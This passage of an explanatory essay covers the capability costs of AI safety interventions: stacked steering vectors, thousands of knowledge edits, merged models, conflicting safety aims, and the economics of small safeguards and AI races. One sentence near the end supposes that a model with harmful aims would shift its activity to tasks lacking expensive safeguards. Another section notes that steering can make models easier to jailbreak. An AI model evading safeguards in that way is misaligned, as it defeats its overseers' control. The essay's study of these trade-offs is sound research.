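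Adding the five vectors at five separate layers worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking changed about as much as when each vector was added alone, and next-word accuracy fell by only a couple of percentage points. The researchers measured accuracy only for the five vectors together, so we can't tell whether the losses from each vector added up.

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) showed in *ORBIT* that sums fail partly because of geometry. Vectors for different behaviours differ in length, so the longest dominates the sum. They also point in related directions. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 if opposed. The cosine was −0.45 for "concise" and "expert" answers and 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic" ones. If the vectors have equal lengths, adding them gives each behaviour only 55% of its intended push in the first pair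 and 146% in the second.

Ghasemi and colleagues then steered three models towards one, two or three traits, such as humour and deception. When simply adding the steering vectors, they used the greatest strength at which the writing stayed coherent. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average gain per trait was 1.26 points out of 10 with one trait, 0.74 with two and 0.41 with three. If each vector did independent damage and the total damage were held fixed, each could keep 71% of its strength with two traits and 58% with three. The gains fell to 59% and 33% of the single-trait gain, which suggests that the damage overlapped or the vectors partly cancelled.

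Their own method rotates the activations once towards all the targets and keeps their length fixed. Its gains were larger and shrank less, falling from 2.56 points with one trait to 1.83 with three. Accuracy on most of six short benchmarks stayed within 3 points of the unsteered model's, however many traits they steered.

Researchers disagree about where to add the vectors. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), using two vectors at once weakened the traits by at least 15% with every method, and spreading the vectors across layers tended to make the text less coherent. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that plain addition works reliably if each vector has a suitable layer and strength, and that vectors combine better the closer they are to perpendicular. *SYNC* (2026) describes another approach, which averages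 the vectors to avoid moving the activations too far. This limits the damage, but gives each of n behaviours only 1/n of its own vector.

Some evidence suggests that interventions can share a weak point, though in safety rather than capability. Steering a model towards one behaviour can make it easier to trick into answering harmful requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) isolates the part of each steering vector that causes this, for three behaviours in three models. The cosines between these parts ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, so steering towards several of the behaviours would probably weaken the same defences repeatedly. The overlap also makes a common repair possible. Removing an average of the harmful directions from a sycophancy vector reduced the rise in successful attacks from 10.6 points to 4.7, and the vector still changed sycophancy.

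### Thousands of edits to one model

The longest stacks come from knowledge editing, which changes a few of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact. Researchers have applied thousands of these small, deliberate edits to a single model, though most edits are not safety measures.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly edited the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and a smaller model using a method called ROME. At first the models slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at language tasks. Then, after about 100 to 1,000 edits, a single "disabling edit" made each model unusable. On average, disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The stacking formula assumes steps of similar size, so it could not have predicted this.

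In other experiments, the decline accelerates over many edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in 20 equal rounds with the MEMIT method. General language ability held steady at first, fell quickly after round 10 and had almost disappeared by round 20. Even if every edit pushed in exactly the same direction, the formula predicts that a quarter of the final damage would occur in the first ten rounds. The collapse therefore looks steeper than the formula allows, although right-or-wrong scoring may have hidden some early damage.

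Part of the explanation is that the edits get bigger. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that each edit enlarges the weights, which makes the editing method compute a larger change next time, so the weights grow roughly exponentially. If each edit were 1% larger than the one before, 200 independent edits would reduce capability about eight times as much as 100, instead of twice as much. When Liu and colleagues rescaled the target of each edit to a size typical of the original model, the model withstood more than four times as many edits. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that MEMIT enlarged the edited weight tables in Llama 3 8B more than tenfold, and that no edit shrank them.

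Overlap can also increase as edits accumulate. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) finds that in models that handle both images and text, later edits keep changing the same small set of parameters, mostly in the same direction. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues analyse a worst case in which every edit disturbs the same fragile direction in the activations. The disturbance then grows in proportion to the number of edits, so a second-order loss of capability grows with the square of that number. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model they tested lost an average of 2.7 points of accuracy after ten ROME edits. After 100 edits, its accuracy fell almost to zero, whereas a loss proportional to the number of edits would have been 27 points.

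Methods that keep edits independent do better. AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave the model's output nearly unchanged on a sample of existing knowledge, much as Niu and colleagues did for safety training. In the same tests, it kept reasoning close to the original level after 100 edits. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that a finite sample can protect existing knowledge only approximately, so each edit does a little damage, which accumulates. Zhang and colleagues instead blocked changes to the strongest patterns in the weights, which general ability mostly depends on, and extended editing to 20,000 facts.

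Early edits can help later ones. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that rescale each edit using running statistics from all previous edits. It proves, under stated assumptions, that the changes approach right angles to one another and stay limited in size. In a sequence of 20,000 edits, the last 10,000 succeeded more often when they followed the first 10,000 than when they were made without them. The earlier edits helped by making the statistics more accurate. This result does not show that later edits repaired earlier damage to capability.

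Losses can also level off. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged fell from 100% after one edit to about 67% after ten, then was about 73% after 100. But a developer can't assume a plateau will last. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two methods that performed about as well as the others at 200 edits but fell to near zero at 250.

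### Combining different kinds of intervention

In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of editing, compression and unlearning, which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge. The order of the interventions often mattered a great deal, which it wouldn't if they were fixed steps that added up to the same total. With one unlearning method, the success of edits, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.40 to 0.67 depending on whether editing came first. With another, called RMU, it differed by at most 0.01.

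RMU and MEMIT combined well even when both changed the same layers, so interventions don't have to be kept in separate parts of a model. Kolbeinsson and colleagues attribute the result to how precisely each method targets its own subject. They also found that a broad benchmark can miss interactions. For one pair of editing and compression methods, the order in which they were applied changed edit success by 0.24 but had almost no effect on MMLU scores.

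### Successive training stages and merged models

Post-training stages are much larger steps. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 models with the versions they were trained from. They separately counted the questions each model newly got wrong and those it newly got right, because learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly about culture and general knowledge, and improved mathematics. Reasoning training that started from a base model caused similar forgetting and larger gains.

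Gains and losses therefore partly offset each other in an average score. The comparison doesn't show whether one stage makes the next more harmful, because each model had its own starting point. In the safety training of Llama 3.1 8B described earlier, the preference stage lowered instruction following more than the supervised stage had. Positive overlap would produce that pattern, but the preference stage may have been more damaging on its own. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught a model new facts in five successive batches. The model gradually forgot a little of the earlier batches, but its MMLU score didn't fall.

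Merging combines the parameters of models trained separately from the same starting point. Adding their changes gives the stacking formula. If the changes in two models reduce capability independently, averaging them halves the loss of capability but also halves each safety gain.

In practice, Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting. The formula assumes that the models are still close to one shared optimum, but long training may have moved them too far from it. Young's geometry also suggests modest expectations, because averaging a model's parameters from before and after safety training moves along a straight line, which falls short of the curved frontier of best possible trade-offs. Averaging each layer differently can bring the result closer to that frontier.

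### When two safety aims conflict

Safety aims can also conflict with each other, and Young works out how preserving a capability affects the conflict. Let ρ be the cosine between two safety directions, and let a and b be the cosines between the capability direction and each of them. If the developer holds capability fixed, only the parts of the safety directions at right angles to the capability direction remain usable. The angle θ between those parts satisfies

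cos θ = (ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The developer can then improve both aims equally, each by cos(θ/2) times the most that either could gain alone under the same constraint. The table uses two safety directions at right angles (ρ = 0) and a step of length B.

| a | b | Equal gain, as a share of each aim's own maximum | Equal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71% | 0.71B |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 88% | 0.71B |
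| 0.6 | 0.6 | 47% | 0.37B |

In the second row, improving the capability helps one aim and hurts the other. In Young's example, better reasoning makes a model more helpful but less harmless. Holding reasoning fixed removes that source of conflict, and Young concludes that the trade-off between the two aims strictly improves.

The equal gain is still 0.71B and has improved only relative to each aim's own maximum, which has fallen from B to 0.8B. A constraint removes options, so preserving a capability can make two safety aims more compatible but can never increase what the developer can achieve on both. In the third row, both aims would benefit from the same change in capability, and ruling it out nearly halves the equal gain.

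Young states the result for every case in which a and b have opposite signs, but it can fail when the aims already conflict strongly. With a = 0.9, b = −0.1 and ρ = −0.5, holding capability fixed changes the cosine between the aims from −0.5 to about −0.95, which makes them almost directly opposed. The proof works whenever ρ is at least as large as ab.

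## What does a small intervention buy, and which costs does the argument leave out?

A small safety intervention can benefit the public far more than it costs the developer, an imbalance economists have studied in pricing and investment. But the gain is still small, and there is almost none if a single failure can cause a disaster. Monitoring, testing and delay also cost money from the first hour, because training a model doesn't make them free. If a few tasks carry most of the risk, a developer may do better to spend heavily on those than to change the model slightly everywhere.

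### Near-rational behaviour

Economists call a choice near-rational if it is so little worse than the best one that the person has hardly any reason to correct it. In 1985 George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued that such choices can have large effects on an economy. Suppose the money supply falls and demand drops, which slightly lowers each firm's most profitable price. A firm that keeps its old price loses only a second-order amount of profit. But firms with some power over their prices already charge too much and produce too little from the public's point of view. When many of them fail to cut prices, output falls further, and the public's loss is first-order.

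Ball and Romer (1987), in *Are Prices Too Sticky?*, pointed out that the first-order effect of unchanged prices is a gain when the money supply rises, because output increases, and a loss when it falls. Over many rises and falls these effects average to zero, leaving second-order losses for firms and the public. In their model, the public's loss was only 1.4 times the firms' loss under plausible assumptions. It reached 72 times when firms charged twice their marginal cost and workers' response to pay was 40 times as strong as in the plausible case.

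A safety intervention has a first-order safety gain only if it consistently pushes the model towards safety. Most interventions probably do, because developers choose the direction. One that made half of the answers safer and the other half less safe by the same amount would have no first-order gain, even if it barely reduced capability.

Hassan and Mertens (2011), in *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment*, estimated a much larger imbalance. In their model of the stock market, households make small errors in the same direction when they forecast productivity. If the average household is slightly too optimistic, share prices rise, and other households mistake the rise for good news and push prices higher. Prices then carry less information for everyone. A household could gain 0.13% of lifetime consumption by avoiding its own errors, but 5.31% if all the others avoided theirs.

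These results also explain why a developer might neglect a safety measure that barely reduces capability. A developer slightly less careful than the public would like loses almost nothing by staying that way. Because the measure sacrifices so little capability, the developer has one less reason to resist it, but someone still has to want it adopted.

### Marginal competition

Hanson (2012) bases his advice in *Marginal charity* on the same imbalance. People and organisations mostly choose prices, qualities and locations for private gain, and the best choice for everyone else is usually slightly different. Moving slightly towards that choice helps others while giving up almost no private gain.

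Tabarrok, in *Marginal Competition* (2026), works this out for a monopolist. In one example, a good costs $2 to make and people buy 10 − p units at a price of p dollars. The most profitable price is $6, which earns the monopolist $16 and causes a deadweight loss of $8.

| Price cut | Profit lost | Deadweight loss removed | Value created per dollar of profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.40 | $39.50 |
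| $1 | $1 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| $2 | $4 | $6 | $1.50 |
| $4 | $16 | $8 | $0.50 |

A small price cut creates value roughly equal to the cut times the quantity sold. A monopolist that sells 100 million units a year could create about $1 million of value by charging one cent less.

The same reasoning applies to quality. Tabarrok suggests that a social media company could make its site noticeably less toxic, and lose almost no advertising revenue, by giving slightly less weight to how likely a post is to spread. Tabarrok reports no experiment testing this prediction. If it is right, public pressure without legal threats may be enough to bring about small improvements, because companies have little reason to resist.

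An AI developer chooses more than a model's parameters. It also chooses how strict its classifiers are and how long to test the model. Suppose it has set a classifier's threshold to maximize profit, so that the revenue lost by blocking a few more legitimate requests equals the savings in lawsuits and bad publicity from blocking more harmful ones. A slightly stricter threshold then lowers profit only at second order, so the argument holds for profit even though capability falls at first order. People outside the company gain at first order, because the developer counted only the harm it pays for when it set the threshold.

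The argument doesn't hold for a safeguard that the developer finds unprofitable in any amount. The most profitable amount is then zero, the lowest possible amount, and the first dollar spent can reduce profit by most of a dollar.

### Small steps leave most of the harm

The ratio of gain to cost is highest for the smallest steps, but a developer who maximized this ratio would do almost nothing. Suppose a model causes $100 million of harm to outsiders each year, and a step of size 1 prevents $10 million of it and costs the developer $1 million in profit. For larger steps, the harm prevented grows in proportion to the step's size, and the lost profit grows with the square of its size.

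| Size of step | Harm prevented | Profit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1 million | $0.01 million | $0.99 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| 2.5 | $25 million | $6.25 million | $18.75 million |
| 5 | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

With the smallest step, outsiders gain $100 for each dollar the developer loses, but 99% of the harm remains. A step of 5 is best for society as a whole, and there the developer loses half as much as outsiders gain. A step half that size achieves three-quarters of the net gain for a quarter of the lost profit, so moderate steps offer a better tradeoff than either extreme.

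### When one failure is enough

The table assumes that each step prevents the same amount of harm. That assumption is reasonable for scams or insults, where each incident adds its own damage, but poor for a disaster that needs only one success. Suppose 1,000 people try to get instructions for a weapon from a model, each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability, and one success is enough to cause the disaster.

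| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.9% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Halving the success rate from 1% halves the expected number of successes but barely changes the chance of a disaster. Safety still improves from the first step, as the argument requires, but so slowly that a step small enough to sacrifice little capability adds almost no safety. Most of the benefit comes after the success rate has fallen tenfold.

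*Safety tax functions*, a blog post, starts from a version of this picture with a sharp threshold, where a technology at a given level of capability needs a certain level of safety to avert the risk. It then replaces the threshold with gradual changes in risk and lets the necessary spending on safety vary as the technology becomes more capable. A safeguard that is sufficient for one model may therefore be insufficient for its successor.

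A threshold can also make a small step unusually valuable. Tabarrok gives the example of a market where a slight reduction in start-up costs brings in a new competitor. Developers rarely know where a safety threshold lies. If it is equally likely to be anywhere within some range, the chance of crossing it is proportional to the size of the step, so the expected gain is again first-order. A threshold undermines the case for small steps mainly when the developer has good reason to think it is far away.

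### Small losses in a close race

A second-order loss of capability can still be expensive if all customers choose the best model. Suppose two developers are evenly matched, the difference between their models' scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the winner earns $10 billion. A safety step that lowers one model's score by 0.1 points reduces its developer's chance of winning from 50% to 46%, an expected loss of about $400 million. Because the capability loss is second-order, half the step lowers the score by only a quarter as much, which leaves a 49% chance. If the standard deviation were only 0.1 points, the full step would reduce the chance of winning to 16%.

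If chance plays no part in who wins, the loss jumps as soon as one side falls behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game in which a safe move advanced them by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) explains that the player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied players split it. If both players made five safe moves, each would get 50. If one of them made one of those moves unsafe, that player would get the whole prize but would also run an added risk of losing the winnings.

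Players had about 80% higher odds of choosing the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was only marginally significant and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. A developer that falls behind might similarly abandon more safety than it needs to catch up. But a safe move in the game reduced a player's speed by a third, so the experiment provides little evidence about reactions to very small losses.

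Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies that share the risk of a catastrophe. Each company does best for itself by devoting half of its computing power to making its models more capable. Cutting this share slightly therefore reduces its payoff only to second order, while the lower risk benefits everyone to first order. The benefit is still small. By Gan's figures, if all three cut the share by one percentage point, progress would slow by about three days and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74.8%. A rule binding all three that stretched the same progress from 18 months to 69 would lower it to 4.1%. One company's restraint achieves much less than such a rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. These probabilities follow from assumed inputs, so they are illustrations of the mechanism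 rather than forecasts.

Researchers disagree about how much a small capability loss matters in the market. Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for models sold to software developers, because those customers can switch easily. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* replied in effect that this assumes an efficient market, and predicted that a few large, conservative companies would form a comfortable oligopoly. Competition since then has made that 2023 prediction look doubtful. The paper's other suggestion, that governments require the same safeguards of everyone, holds up better, because the models' ranking doesn't change if they all lose the same 0.1 points.

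### Costs that training doesn't flatten

The hilltop argument covers only lost capability. Other costs can grow in proportion to the size of an intervention, even when the intervention is small. If a monitor that reads every conversation uses 2% of a developer's computing power, one that reads half of them uses 1%. A developer loses about a day of sales for each day of delay, and may also permanently lose customers to a rival.

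Other costs barely shrink when the intervention is smaller. Leike guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that aligning InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from. Most of that went on things such as software and human labelling, which would have cost about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The process took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three when it was repeated later, because the team could reuse much of its code and data.

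Steering a model at a tenth of the usual strength likewise requires about as much testing as steering it at full strength. If an intervention has a fixed cost F and a second-order cost cx², and its gain is proportional to its size x, the cost per unit of gain is lowest at

x = √(F/c)

In the earlier dollar example, c is $1 million. If each intervention also costs $250,000 to build and test, a step of 0.5 gives the lowest cost per unit of safety. Smaller steps cost more per unit because the same $250,000 is spread over less safety.

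### Gooen's concentrated safety tax

Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposes reserving very expensive safeguards for tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, which make up less than 1% of the total. If a safe agent costs 100 times as much to run but handles only 0.1% of actions, total costs rise by about 10%. The money could pay for extra checks while the agent works, or for a different model that is more transparent and more thoroughly vetted.

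Leike had made a similar calculation for AI systems that do alignment research. If that research costs 1% as much as developing the next model, making it 11 times as expensive raises its cost to only 11% of the model's development cost.

A developer has to know which tasks are dangerous. Gooen expects some to be obvious, such as training a frontier model or changing a major company's database. Developers can also redesign their work so that few steps are dangerous, much as a company lets only a few trusted employees use its bank account and has everyone else send them requests.

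A commenter asked what the "top n%" of tasks was a percentage of, and pointed out that developers already run classifiers on every prompt. Gooen replied that those classifiers mainly block openly dangerous questions, while the proposal also covers legitimate work where mistakes would be serious, such as maintaining a database for a nuclear weapons programme.

The calculation also depends on how much computing power the dangerous tasks use. If they need ten times as much as an average task, 0.1% of tasks account for about 1% of the computing power, and the same safeguards almost double total costs. Training a frontier model, one of Gooen's examples, uses far more than ten times the average.

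Gooen concedes that the idea is close to folk wisdom and that it would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks. Suppose the safe agents prevent 99% of the harm on the tasks they handle. If those tasks account for 90% of the total risk, the developer removes 89% of it, but if they account for 10%, it removes only about 10%, however much it spends on each task. Risk may also move to other tasks, because someone who wants to misuse a model will look for tasks without the expensive safeguards, and so might a model with harmful aims.

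### Spreading or concentrating

Many weak, independent interventions reduce capability less than one strong one, but the fixed cost of each limits how many a developer should use. In the earlier example, preventing $50 million of harm with a single intervention would cost $25.25 million, including $250,000 to build and test it. Using ten independent interventions, each a tenth of the size, would cost $5 million, and using a hundred, each a hundredth of the size, would cost $25.25 million again. The totals for ten and a hundred would be higher if the interventions overlapped.

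Gooen's proposal concerns how to divide safety effort among tasks, so a developer can combine it with several weak interventions. Suppose a share s of tasks carries a share R of the risk, and a developer can either apply a step to every task or apply a larger one to the risky tasks alone. To prevent the same harm, the larger step has to be 1/R times the size. If its cost per task grows with the square of its size, concentrating is cheaper when

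R² > s

The riskiest 1% of tasks would therefore have to carry more than 10% of the total risk. If the overhead is proportional to size, as with a monitor's computing power, concentrating has less overhead whenever R is greater than s, so it would be enough for the same 1% of tasks to carry more than 1% of the risk.

If capability loss grows with the square of the intervention's size, it is even better to set the size for each task in proportion to its risk. Steering makes this practical because an operator can change its strength for each request. If the loss is directly proportional to the size, the developer should intervene on the riskiest tasks first and stop when the additional capability lost would outweigh the additional harm prevented.
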